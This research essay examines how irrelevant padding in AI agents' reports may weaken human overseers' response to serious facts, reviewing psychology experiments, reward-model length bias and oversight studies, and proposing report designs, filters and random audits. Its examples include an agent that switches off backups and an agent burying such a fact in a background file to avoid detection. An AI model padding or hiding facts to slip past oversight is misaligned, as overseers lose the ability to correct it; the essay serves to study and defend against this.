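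Weng and colleagues added irrelevant version tags, timestamps and evaluators' ID numbers to the policy that the judge had to apply, and left the log of the agent's behaviour unchanged. When verdicts changed, they mostly went from safe to unsafe, the opposite of what someone hiding misconduct would want. Official-looking details may make a policy seem stricter, but there is no reason to expect the same details in an agent's log to make the agent look worse.

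Weng and colleagues also show why a test of dilution needs a careful baseline. They ran identical prompts several times to see how often verdicts changed by chance. Rewording a policy without altering its meaning changed up to 9.1% of verdicts beyond that rate. A researcher who compared one padded report with one unpadded report could easily mistake such instability for an effect of the padding.

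### Do models and people make the same mistake?

Models seem better than people at ignoring at least one kind of irrelevant information. In *Judge AI*, Posner (2026) compared human judges with AI models on legal cases and found that sympathy for a party, which is legally irrelevant, influenced the humans but not the models. This result may not carry over to dilution, which pulls judgments toward the middle rather than toward one side. Legal rules also specify what to disregard, and a model reading an agent's log usually has no such rules.

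Extra thought may also affect people and models differently. It seemed to make dilution worse among Tetlock and Boettger's students, whereas reasoning made the models Watanabe and colleagues tested much less sensitive to irrelevant text. The tasks explain some of this contrast. Anyone who works through CHADS₂ step by step will see that osteoarthritis scores no points, but there is no such procedure for deciding how much weight Robert's tennis deserves. Judging how serious an agent's action was is more like judging Robert, so reasoning might help less there, or even do harm.

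No experiment published in 2026 appears to have had a reviewing model rate the same serious fact with and without neutral text. This experiment would be easier to run with models than with people. A model in a fresh conversation doesn't remember its earlier ratings, as a person would, so it can rate both versions hundreds of times.

The model would need to give a number instead of a verdict, and then state the key fact. Half of the reports should contain a reassuring fact instead of a damaging one, as in the experiments with two versions of Robert. Otherwise researchers could not tell dilution from a general tendency to rate padded reports as more worrying.

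## What could a padded AI report do to a human overseer?

People still make many of the final decisions about AI agents. Pan and colleagues studied 86 agent systems in use across 26 fields and found that 74% relied mainly on human evaluation, according to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026). The overseer, as we use the term here, is the person who reads an agent's report and then approves, questions or stops its work.

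The overseer has to find the important fact in the report, judge how serious it is, and act if it seems serious enough. Suppose an agent that looks after a company's servers mentions in one line of its daily report that it switched off the backups because they kept failing.

Length can prevent the first step, because an overseer with ten minutes may stop reading before that line. Overload can interfere with both the first and second steps. Someone who reads every page may lose track of the line, or have no time left to work out that one more fault would now destroy the company's data. Dilution directly affects only the second step, by making the line seem less serious when it comes with the day's disk usage and a list of routine updates. It affects the third step only if the weakened judgment falls below the threshold.

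### A worked example

These numbers are only an illustration. A fact on its own justifies 90% confidence that a system is faulty, and the overseer stops the system at 80%. The report also contains four irrelevant details. An overseer who followed Bayes' rule would stay at 90%, but this one averages, treating each detail as a prediction of 50% and giving it a tenth of the fact's weight. The result is

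(0.9 + 4 × 0.1 × 0.5) / 1.4 = 78.6%

so the system keeps running. With three details the average is 80.8%, and the overseer stops it.

The loss is modest compared with those in the older experiments. The judgment moves 29% of the way back to 50%, compared with 45% in Shanteau's bead task. But the number of details needed to keep the overseer from acting depends heavily on the other assumptions.

| Evidence of a fault | Prediction from each irrelevant detail | Overseer acts at | Details needed to prevent action |
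|---|---|---|---|
| One fact, 90% | 50% | 80% | 4 |
| One fact, 99% | 50% | 80% | 7 |
| Two facts, 90% each | 50% | 80% | 7 |
| One fact, 90% | 2% | 80% | 2 |
| One fact, 90% | 2% | 20% | 39 |
| One fact, 90% | 50% | 20% | No number is enough |

In the 2% rows, the overseer knows that only 2% of such systems are faulty and uses that figure when a detail doesn't help.

A threshold of 80% suits someone who thinks that stopping a sound system is four times as bad as letting a faulty one run. When a fault could be dangerous, the reverse is usually true, and a sensible overseer would act at 20% or less. Preventing action would then take far more padding. An agent's log can easily hold 39 irrelevant entries, but readers may skim most of them instead of giving each one a tenth of the diagnostic fact's weight.

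The example also assumes that the system runs until someone stops it. This matters because dilution favours whatever happens when the overseer does nothing. If the agent instead needed approval first, and the overseer approved only when 80% sure that all was well, the same four details would raise that confidence from 10% to 21%, still far too low for approval.

### Padding without intent

An AI system can pad its reports without trying to hide anything. Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that scores answers in place of human judges. If answers that look thorough get higher scores, training will produce reports that look thorough, whatever their effect on readers.

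Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, tested for such a bias by having GPT-4o lengthen answers while changing as little else as possible. One short answer said that regular exercise strengthens the heart and muscles and reduces stress. The longer version gave the same three benefits but added mentions of jogging, cycling, a 30-minute daily minimum and the hormone cortisol. The researchers tested such pairs on four reward models and three general models acting as judges, and report that models preferred the longer version 60.1% of the time. The preference is mild in any one comparison, but training repeats such comparisons many times.

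Not every reward model has this bias. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five of them on school arithmetic by pairing right answers with wrong ones. DeBERTa scored the right answer higher 83.7% of the time when it was verbose, but only 49.5% of the time when it was concise. The other four did better when the right answer was concise. Training could therefore push a model toward or away from padding, depending on the reward model. Arithmetic may also understate the problem, since thoroughness is easier to mistake for quality in a report than in arithmetic.

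### How much do AI systems pad?

Borisov, Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?*, came close to measuring padding directly. They wrote 304 prompts that need only a very short reply, worked out the shortest correct, clear and sufficient reply to each, and counted how many extra characters 76 models used. Asked for the largest planet in the solar system, GPT-3.5 Turbo answered "Jupiter". DeepSeek-V3.2 added true but unrequested details about the planet's diameter, mass and composition, and about a storm that has lasted at least 400 years.

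GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, did best overall, with a typical excess of 23 characters. GPT-5.2 came ninth with 87, about one sentence, and most of the models added more than that. Newer models tended to add slightly more than older ones, but the correlation was weak (0.21). An extra sentence or two would hardly trouble an overseer, and the prompts were very different from a request to account for a day's work. The study shows that models add true but unnecessary material without being asked, but it doesn't establish how much a long report would contain.

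*MIRA* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026), an audit of medical answers from five models, uses the term "information dilution" for almost the opposite of padding, so it is less relevant here than the term suggests. It scored answers from 1 to 5 for how much key content they omitted or weakened, such as thresholds, timelines, risks and next steps, with 5 the worst. Across 4,320 versions of 60 health questions, the models' average scores ranged from 2.2 to 2.9. Answers scored about 0.12 points worse when the wording suggested that the person asking knew little about medicine.

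Two medically trained reviewers checked 230 of the answers and found no factual errors. The audit therefore shows that an accurate answer can omit something its reader needs, but it doesn't show that irrelevant details weaken the effect of relevant ones. Omission is a separate danger for an overseer, who can't recover a missing fact by reading more carefully.

Tests of long AI-written research reports check for repetition more than irrelevance. *Understanding DeepResearch via Reports* (2025) uses a model to score every pair of paragraphs for overlap and averages the scores. A report full of irrelevant paragraphs would pass this test as long as no two of them repeated each other.

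Agents also differ greatly in how much they write about similar work. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined fixes that coding agents proposed for slow software. The median description was 39 words long for Codex and 393 for Copilot. For each agent, accepted and rejected fixes had descriptions of similar length, which is evidence against length alone swaying reviewers. But length doesn't show how much of a description was irrelevant, and a reviewer who accepted a fix may still have overlooked a fault in it.

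### How people read what AI systems write

Miller (2018) warned of this danger in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, before AI agents were writing long reports. He surveyed more than 250 publications, mostly about how people explain things to one another, to find lessons for AI systems that must explain their decisions. If a system presents a whole chain of causes, he wrote, the less relevant parts may "dilute those parts that are crucial" to the person's question. He based this on Tetlock and Boettger's work, not on experiments with AI explanations. Researchers have since run many such experiments, but most measured whether people notice errors.

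In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied how people check Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, actions, summaries and screenshots as it works. Twelve employees of a large technology firm, all familiar with agents, used it for three tasks. Of the 31 attempts that didn't run out of time or break down, 16 ended with a wrong result. In one case, the log showed three items added to an online food order when the basket held only two, and the participant believed the log. Several participants found the display verbose and repetitive, and one said it was hard to go back after missing the point.

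The researchers then built a display around the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. When twelve more people used it, they found errors faster, but their accuracy did not meaningfully improve. Those who missed an error were also more confident that the agent was right.

*Looks Fine to Me* (2026) describes a similar problem among 36 people who worked on programming tasks with an agent. Some of the agent's output contained defects that caused no visible failure, and participants who missed them were often highly confident. Many ran only general checks that could not have exposed the defect. Others had evidence of a defect but misinterpreted it. Misinterpretation occurs at the second step, as dilution does, but the researchers do not attribute it to irrelevant text.

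Studies that varied the length of AI answers are closer to the question, but their results are hard to interpret. Friedman, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Short, Not Too Long*, asked 24 professionals to judge AI answers to reasoning questions. They estimate that people caught 54% of wrong answers of medium length, 31% of long ones and 25% of short ones. But only seven of the 15 answers were wrong, so each length can have included only a few of them, and some errors may have been easier to spot than others. The longest answer had only 150 words, and the additional words were reasoning about the question, not irrelevant details.

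Longer text can also have the opposite effect to dilution. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which people estimated the probability that an AI model's answer was right. Longer explanations made them more confident in the answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones. Readers may have taken length as a sign of accuracy.

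If a report concludes that everything went well, its length may make the overseer more confident in that conclusion. If the report also contains a damaging fact, the irrelevant material around it may make the overseer take the fact less seriously. Both effects would make the overseer less likely to act on that fact.

It is uncertain how much AI explanations mislead people. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people difficult science and mathematics problems with AI answers, half of them wrong. Participants accepted 57% of the answers when they saw no explanation and 66% when they saw an argument that the answer was right. Palod and colleagues conclude that such explanations persuade people without informing them. But most of the increase came from correct answers, for which acceptance rose from 61% to 75%. Acceptance of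 wrong answers rose only from about 53% to 58%, a difference that chance could easily produce with 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person.

### Analysts with richer reports

The best evidence about experts at work comes from financial analysts. FactSet, a financial data company, added an AI tool to its platform in December 2023. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) compared analysts' reports that cited FactSet with reports that did not, before and after that date. Relative to the others, the FactSet reports came to use 26% more sources and cover 24% more topics, but their forecasts became less accurate by 0.157 standard deviations.

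The decline occurred mainly among analysts who followed many companies, worked in small teams or revised several forecasts on the same day. Xue and colleagues also trained a statistical model to forecast earnings from the information in the reports, and its accuracy did not decline. Busy analysts were apparently making poorer use of information that had not got worse.

This looks more like overload than dilution. The evidence in the reports conflicted more, but the reports had not become more redundant or harder to read, and analysts with enough time could cope. The richer reports did set off less trading, by about 21% of the average, which bears on the final step. Perhaps readers respond less to a fact when a report contains more of everything, or investors correctly gave less weight to poorer forecasts. Xue and colleagues could also see only which reports cited FactSet, not which analysts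 had used the AI tool.

### The case against

Overseers may be less prone to dilution because they are trained. Shelton's audit partners resisted irrelevant information better than junior auditors did, but AI agents change so quickly that few overseers can build up comparable experience. General experience is not enough. The analysts studied by Xue and colleagues had worked for 16.5 years on average, and their forecasts still got worse when they were busy. Having to justify a decision doesn't reliably help either, since it increased dilution among Tetlock and Boettger's students. Training should reduce the effect when overseers know the system well, but it protects them only weakly when the system is new.

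People who read many AI reports may also learn to discount them. Liu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Copilot or Culprit?*, studied 120,918 reports of software bugs, some written with AI's help. The AI-assisted reports tended to be more complete but were not necessarily more valid. When an AI system had discovered the bug, software maintainers took 0.93 fewer actions per report than on other reports. A reviewer who has seen many plausible false alarms has good reason to be sceptical. But scepticism about everything an AI system writes would not cure dilution, because it would also weaken the response to a true and serious fact.

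A better objection is that overseers can question the system. Participants in the grade experiments couldn't ask Robert whether he had passed his last exam, but an overseer can ask an agent whether the backups are running, and the answer would present the important fact on its own. A judgment of 78.6% should also lead an overseer to ask, so the worked example exaggerates the danger by allowing only two choices. When asking is quick and the answers are reliable, there is much less reason for concern.

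Being able to ask questions helps less if the report leaves the overseer feeling that there is nothing to ask. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), people were less likely to ask a follow-up question when an AI answer came with an explanation. They also relied more on the answer, whether it was right or wrong. A long report might also discourage questions, although the explanations in the study were relevant to the question, unlike padding.

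An alarming fact may also be hard to ignore. A reader who skims is more likely to notice a line about deleted data than one about a changed setting. But the reader may still give the alarming fact too little weight after noticing it. McHugh and Igou found that dilution of moral judgments was more robust for bad actors than for good ones, so bad news is not generally immune. In the averaging model, a fact's strength as evidence protects it better than its shock value does. A fact that justifies 99% confidence can withstand six irrelevant details, compared with three for one that justifies 90%. Many serious facts about software also don't seem alarming at first. A line recording that the agent switched off the backups looks like routine maintenance until the reader thinks about what could happen next.

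Miller's survey contains another reason for doubt. In a later experiment by Tetlock and colleagues, dilution disappeared when participants learned that the details about a person had been selected at random. Similarly, an overseer who knows that an agent logs everything automatically may not look for meaning in the disk usage. But participants in the theft-story experiment also knew that chance had selected the clues, and many still abandoned what they had learned. An agent's written summary differs from an automatic log because readers may assume that the agent included each detail for a reason.

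### How much of this is extrapolation?

The central claim, that irrelevant details in an agent's report could weaken an overseer's response to a fact the overseer has noticed, is an extrapolation. Researchers have shown that people miss errors when they check an agent's work, and that AI models add true but unnecessary material to short answers. Psychologists have found dilution in some judgments about people, products and urns, but not in others. No published experiment appears to have tested the claim itself.

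The worked example can't fill that gap because it assumes that overseers average and give each detail a tenth of the fact's weight. Nobody has measured that weight for agent reports. In urn experiments it has ranged from about zero, among LaBella and Koehler's participants, to almost four tenths for each mixed pair in Shanteau's bead task. Padding would have no effect if the weight were zero, but a single detail would bring the overseer below 80% if it were four tenths.

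### A direct experiment

To test the claim, researchers could write reports from simulated agents and control which agents are faulty. Participants would first learn that half of the agents are faulty, and how often each type of log entry appears in reports from faulty and sound ones. One entry, such as an unexplained gap in the log, would be nine times as common in reports from faulty agents, so a participant who sees it should be 90% confident that the agent is faulty. The irrelevant entries would be equally common in both groups, so they should not change that figure.

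Each participant would read one report containing the important entry alone, or with 4 or 40 irrelevant ones. To separate dilution from overload, the main groups would see the important entry again just before answering. Other groups would not get this reminder, to measure how much harm length and overload add. To rule out a general suspicion of long reports, some participants would instead receive a reassuring entry, nine times as common among sound agents as among unsound ones.

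After giving an estimate, participants would stop the agent, let it continue, or pay a small fee to ask it a question. Stopping a sound agent would cost them four times as much as letting a faulty one continue, so when choosing between those two, they should stop it only if they think the chance that it is faulty is above 80%. Including the question would test whether overseers who become less certain seek more information, as the objection about questioning assumes.

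The researchers would need about 525 people in each group to have a 90% chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 standard deviations. It would be hard to find that many people who oversee AI agents for a living, so the researchers might run the full design with other participants and repeat only the most important comparison with professionals.

A second version of the experiment should use logs from real agents, with specialists rating in advance which entries are irrelevant. This would show whether an effect found under artificial conditions also occurs with the reports that overseers read.

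## What reduces dilution?

Until someone runs that experiment, people who design AI reports have to rely on remedies that researchers tested on other readers. Experience and moderate time pressure seem to protect some auditors, but a report can't provide either. Researchers have also tried changing how people read, how they answer and what information they receive. Methods that leave the irrelevant information in have mostly failed or given uncertain results. Removing it works, but someone has to decide which information is irrelevant.

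### Sorting without removing

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Kemmelmeier, 2004) reports three experiments, with 259 participants in total, on whether separating diagnostic from nondiagnostic items reduces dilution. The effect disappeared only when participants actively removed the nondiagnostic items before making their judgment. Explicit instructions to distinguish the two kinds of items did not reduce it.

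The experiments tested two explanations of dilution. One is that people use irrelevant details because they assume the speaker had a reason to mention them. In that case, deciding that a detail is useless should stop it from affecting their judgment. The other is that details change the reader's overall picture of a person, and can keep doing so even after the reader has labelled them useless. The results favour the second explanation. They are also consistent with Meyvis and Janiszewski's finding that shoppers recognised that some product information was irrelevant but still let it weaken their beliefs. They are harder to reconcile with *The conversational basis for the dilution effect*, in which a warning was enough to reduce dilution, though Kemmelmeier has disputed that result.

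Leaving out irrelevant details prevents dilution, and removing them still works after people have read them. An overseer who receives a padded report could therefore strike out the irrelevant details and judge what remains. A small effect may persist, because experiments with an average of 86 people could easily miss one.

Highlighting the important fact is less drastic than removing the rest. In Sivanathan and Kakkar's study of drug warnings, printing the serious side effects in large red type restored people's concern about them. *Mitigating the Attraction Effect with Visualizations* reports a test of highlighting on a related bias, in which inferior options on a chart affect people's choices between better ones. Highlighting the better options weakened the bias but did not eliminate it.

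### Thinking about the opposite conclusion

Another approach is to leave the information unchanged and give readers a different goal. In *The Effects of Information Type and Thinking Purpose on Dilution Effect*, 孫 and 李 (Sun and Li, 2004) gave participants diagnostic facts with or without irrelevant details. They asked some participants to consider the opposite conclusion, and others to try to be unbiased, prepare to explain their judgment, relate the question to their own values, or think about the impression they would make. A comparison group received no particular instruction. Only considering the opposite eliminated dilution.

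Sun and Li suggest that considering the opposite conclusion gives people a second reference point for correcting their judgment. It may also prompt them to consider the half of the likelihood ratio that they usually neglect. Someone who suspects that Robert is a poor student may notice that playing tennis does not fit a poor student and become less sure. If they then ask whether it fits a good student any better, they will see that it is irrelevant.

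The finding needs replication. Suppose that none of the five instructions worked, and that each comparison had an 80% chance of detecting dilution. At least one comparison would miss it about two times in three, and that instruction would appear to work. Thinking of reasons against a conclusion can also make people less confident in it, so the difference between the groups may have disappeared because judgments based on the diagnostic facts alone became weaker. That would not help an overseer facing a real danger.

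In a separate experiment with 78 people, Sun and Li varied the irrelevant details. Dilution was absent only when the details were both untypical and of little use for other judgments about people. But Peters and Rothbart found that typical details could prevent dilution. Sun and Li's experiment had only about 16 people in each group, too few to settle the disagreement. Report writers therefore have no reliable way to tell which irrelevant details are safe to leave in.

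Other attempts to change how people think have been less promising. *The effects of construal level on dilution effect* (Yang, 2017) found no dilution when participants' thinking, the diagnostic fact and the irrelevant details were all concrete. It also found none when participants thought abstractly and both kinds of information were concrete, so a match between thinking and information can't be the whole explanation. Perry tested whether guidance from the US audit regulator would reduce dilution among accountants and found no consistent effect.

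### Answering in frequencies

People often reason better about frequencies, such as "8 out of 100 companies", than about probabilities, such as "8%". Eilifsen and colleagues tested whether answering in frequencies would also reduce the effect of irrelevant information on auditors' judgments. Their participants were Norwegian graduate students in auditing, most of whom already worked as auditors.

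All participants learned that about 1% of an accounting firm's clients commit fraud. A screening profile matched about 79% of fraudulent clients and 9.6% of honest ones. By Bayes' rule, a client who matches the profile has a 7.7% chance of being fraudulent. Participants also read three warning signs, such as a client's staff restricting auditors' access to information. Half then estimated the probability that one such client was fraudulent, and the other half estimated how many of 100 such clients were. Both groups answered again after reading three more details.

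| Added details | Form of answer | First estimate | Second estimate | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable | Probability | 69.7% | 44.3% | −25.4 |
| Favourable | Frequency | 25.7% | 17.4% | −8.3 |
| Neutral | Probability | 47.7% | 42.5% | −5.2 |
| Neutral | Frequency | 29.2% | 20.9% | −8.3 |
| Unfavourable | Probability | 62.4% | 62.4% | 0.0 |
| Unfavourable | Frequency | 42.4% | 47.5% | +5.1 |

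Frequencies significantly reduced the fall in estimates only when the details were favourable to the client. Even then, much of the advantage came from the frequency group's lower first estimate, since 25.7% has less room to fall than 69.7%. Both groups lost a similar share of their first estimate (32% and 36%). The frequency group still lost less in terms of odds, so the format may have helped a little.

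The groups were also small and noisy. The three probability groups read identical information before making their first estimates, yet the averages of those estimates ranged from 48% to 70%. The table covers 108 people, after the researchers excluded 66 who classified the evidence differently from the experts. In slides titled *Mitigating the Dilution Effect of Non-diagnostic Information on Auditors' Judgments*, the researchers report a similar pattern among all 174.

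Some of the fall in the auditors' estimates of fraud may have been reasonable. The researchers chose the details by asking seven audit managers whether each one pointed to fraud, but a manager who answered no might still have thought it pointed away from fraud. One favourable detail, for example, was that management investigates departures from the company's controls. If that is evidence against fraud, the auditors were right to lower their estimates.

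A second experiment, with 110 participants, used more clearly irrelevant details, such as a cut in the client's property taxes. No group's average changed by more than 2.2 points. With favourable details, estimates rose by 0.9 points in the probability group and fell by 0.5 in the frequency group. Eilifsen and colleagues count this as further support for frequencies, but only a fall could be dilution here, so the experiment produced almost no dilution for either format to reduce.

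The main reason to use frequencies is therefore that they improve the first estimate. In the first experiment, those estimates averaged 32% in frequencies and 60% in probabilities. The warning signs justified an estimate above 7.7%, though nobody can calculate how far above. An overseer could reasonably answer in frequencies for that reason, but should not rely on them to protect against padding.

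### A checklist that increased dilution

Checklists increased dilution in Wood's study, where irrelevant facts lowered fraud ratings only among the audit seniors who filled one in. Accounting researchers had proposed checklists as a remedy because they expected a list of warning signs to direct attention to what matters.

Her checklist had 19 risk factors, each with yes and no boxes. Wood argues that such a list works as a description of a typical fraudulent company, so it encourages the feature-by-feature comparison in which even a recycling programme counts as reassuring. Ticking "no" many times might also reassure an auditor, but seniors ticked the same boxes whether or not the case contained irrelevant facts, so the ticking alone can't explain the difference.

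The evidence that the checklist did harm is weaker than it first appears. The two groups' responses to the irrelevant facts differed by 0.78 points on a ten-point scale, which is significant only in a test that assumes the direction of the difference in advance (p = 0.04). In the high-risk case, seniors who read the irrelevant facts gave almost the same rating with the checklist (6.50) as without it (6.60). The groups' responses differed because the checklist group's rating without those facts was higher (7.00 against 6.07). In the low-risk case, however, seniors who read the irrelevant facts gave a lower rating with the checklist (4.82) than without it (5.37).

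According to Wood, Pincus found in 1989 that auditors who filled in a fraud questionnaire gave a fraudulent company lower risk ratings than auditors who didn't. The questionnaire made no difference when the company was honest.

Wood suggests two changes. An audit senior could fill in the checklist and leave the judgment to a manager, who is less prone to dilution. Or a fixed formula could calculate the first risk rating from the answers. A formula gives no weight to irrelevant details, such as a recycling programme, unless someone includes them in it.

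### The strongest fact first

If people judge the strongest fact before they see anything else, the other facts can't affect that first judgment. In two of the studies where Luan and colleagues tested this procedure, 98 jewellers and car salespeople in Singapore estimated the price of diamonds or the fuel economy of cars. Each person saw two facts together in 50 cases, and in another 50 judged the stronger fact before seeing the other. Three of the four groups were more accurate when they saw the facts one at a time. The exception was a group of jewellers who were already very accurate.

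People who did worst when they saw both facts at once improved the most when they saw one at a time. The procedure probably didn't cause all of that improvement, since some of them had a bad run in those 50 cases and would have done better in any others. But seeing one fact at a time also helped in a third study, which randomly assigned 145 students to different procedures. It raised the correlation between estimates and true values by about 0.07 when the researchers fixed the order, and by 0.08 when students chose it. Of the 27 students who could choose the order in the diamond task, 24 usually looked first at weight, the stronger fact.

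Most of this gain may be unrelated to dilution, because Luan and colleagues found that judging in steps helped mainly by making people more consistent. The direct evidence for putting the stronger fact first is borderline. In the fourth study, students who saw weight first did better than those who saw colour first by 0.048, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.002 to 0.098.

Asking people for an early judgment also achieves little if they later replace it with a diluted one. The auditors in the frequency experiment had already given an estimate based on the warning signs alone, but one group still lowered its estimate by 25 points after receiving more details. Many participants in the Siena experiment abandoned a belief they had just reported.

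### How courts and companies filter by relevance

Courts and company regulators have long tried to keep irrelevant material away from decision-makers. In US federal trials, Rule 401 of the Federal Rules of Evidence defines evidence as relevant if it has "any tendency" to make a fact that matters to the case more or less probable. In Bayesian terms, the evidence must have a likelihood ratio other than 1. Rule 402 bars irrelevant evidence. Rule 403 also lets a judge exclude relevant evidence if dangers such as confusing the issues, misleading the jury or wasting time substantially outweigh its value.

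The remark about Siem's brightly coloured clothes in the mock trial would normally fail the first test, while the poor sighting of the bank robber would pass. A judge could still consider excluding the sighting under Rule 403, but the jury would then lose a little genuine evidence. A filter for AI reports should likewise treat weak evidence differently from worthless evidence.

Companies apply a higher standard, called materiality, when deciding what to tell investors. In *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976), the US Supreme Court held that an omitted fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable shareholder would consider it important in deciding how to vote. The Court rejected a lower standard partly because managers afraid of being sued might "bury the shareholders in an avalanche of trivial information".

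Since 2020, international accounting standards have addressed padding more directly by including facts that a company obscures, as well as facts it omits or misstates, in their definition of material information. A company can obscure material information, for example, by hiding it among immaterial information so that readers can't tell which is which. This rule suits overload better than dilution, because a reader affected by dilution may know which fact is important and still give it too little weight.

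These rules provide a workable test of what belongs in a report. An item should go in the main text if it could change what a sensible reader does. The rules don't prove that filtering improves decisions, because lawmakers and regulators also had other aims, such as fairness and saving time.

### Designing an AI report

For the agent that switched off a company's backups, the report's first screen could show only that fact and what the overseer needs to interpret it: how long the backups have been off, why the agent stopped them, and whether another copy of the data exists. The overseer would rate the severity before seeing anything else. Disk usage and routine updates would go in a separate file that the overseer could open afterwards.

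Background information should go in a separate file, because moving it into a box beside the finding might not help. Hotaling and colleagues found more dilution when they split the two halves of a face apart than when they left them together, though faces are a distant comparison.

There also need to be limits on revising the first rating, because dilution may return if the overseer can freely change it after reading the background. In the worked example, four irrelevant details were enough to prevent action. One safeguard would be to require anyone who lowers a rating to name the log entry that justifies the change. An entry showing that a second backup system had taken over would justify a lower rating, but a list of software updates would not.

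This safeguard may make people too attached to their first rating. Context that could make the fact less serious therefore belongs on the first screen, even if it favours the agent. Nobody appears to have tested this design on overseers. The case for removing irrelevant material is strong, but the benefit of rating severity first is inferred from studies of diamonds and cars.

A report with several serious findings needs a separate rating for each one. Otherwise the minor findings may weaken readers' response to the most serious one, as headaches and dry mouth did in the drug advertisements. If the rest of the log contains nothing relevant, the report can say so in one line. In the Siena study, telling people that there was no new information changed their beliefs less than giving them irrelevant clues did.

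The rating form could also ask what the overseer would expect to see if their conclusion were wrong, and how many of 100 similar cases would end in harm. These questions take little effort to answer, although the evidence that they reduce dilution is weak. A long checklist could be counterproductive. For dangers that people can foresee, a fixed rule is better. For example, if an agent switches off the backups, the system pauses it until someone has checked. Irrelevant information can't weaken such a rule, but the rule covers only the events its writers thought of.

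### What filtering can cost

Filtering out irrelevant information depends on judging correctly what is relevant, and experts disagree about that. The seven audit managers who advised Eilifsen and colleagues rated 41 facts about clients, and they agreed unanimously on whether a fact pointed to fraud for only nine of them. Four of the seven considered it a sign of fraud that a client's managers had tried to justify improper accounting by calling it immaterial, yet the researchers went on to use that fact as nondiagnostic.

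The participants' classifications suggest that many of them would have made mistakes if they had edited a report. In the first experiment, 58 of the 174 participants who completed it classified at least one of the three warning signs as not indicating fraud, although all seven managers had agreed on those signs. A third of the participants might therefore have removed something important. In the second experiment, 87 of the 110 participants rated at least one of the three irrelevant facts as relevant, so most would have left at least one in.

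Facts can also be irrelevant individually but important together. Suppose 10% of sound agents delete old backups and 10% switch off new ones, independently, so 1% do both. Among faulty agents, 10% do both and the rest do neither. Each entry is equally common in both groups, so its likelihood ratio is 1, but the two together have a ratio of 10. A filter that checked the entries one at a time would remove both, and with them the evidence that the company may have no backups left.

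Removing a diagnostic fact can do more harm than keeping an irrelevant one. In the worked example, one irrelevant detail lowers the overseer's confidence from 90% to 86.4%, while removing the only diagnostic fact leaves it at 50%. If every lost percentage point is equally bad, a filter should keep a doubtful item when the chance that it is the diagnostic fact is at least about one in twelve. Filters should therefore remove only what is clearly irrelevant. They should also never delete the original log, because an entry that seems irrelevant now may explain a later failure.

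Whoever operates the filter influences what the overseer sees. If the agent sorts its own log, it could put the line about the backups in the background file, which would be worse than padding because the overseer might never read it. A different model or a fixed set of rules could do the sorting instead, which would remove that opportunity, though either could still make honest mistakes.

In a trial, both sides can argue about what the jury should hear. If the judge excludes evidence, the lawyer who offered it can put its substance on the record so that a higher court can review the decision. An agent's report normally lacks this protection. A company could add something similar by having a second reviewer search the background file for anything that belongs in the main report, and by recording every item the filter moved.

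Random checks would also help. If someone read a random 5% of the background files in full and always recognised a misplaced fact, an agent that hid something every day would have about a 95% chance of being caught within 60 days. An agent that hid one serious fact once would have only a 5% chance of being caught, so dangerous actions such as switching off backups need a fixed alert that does not depend on the filter.
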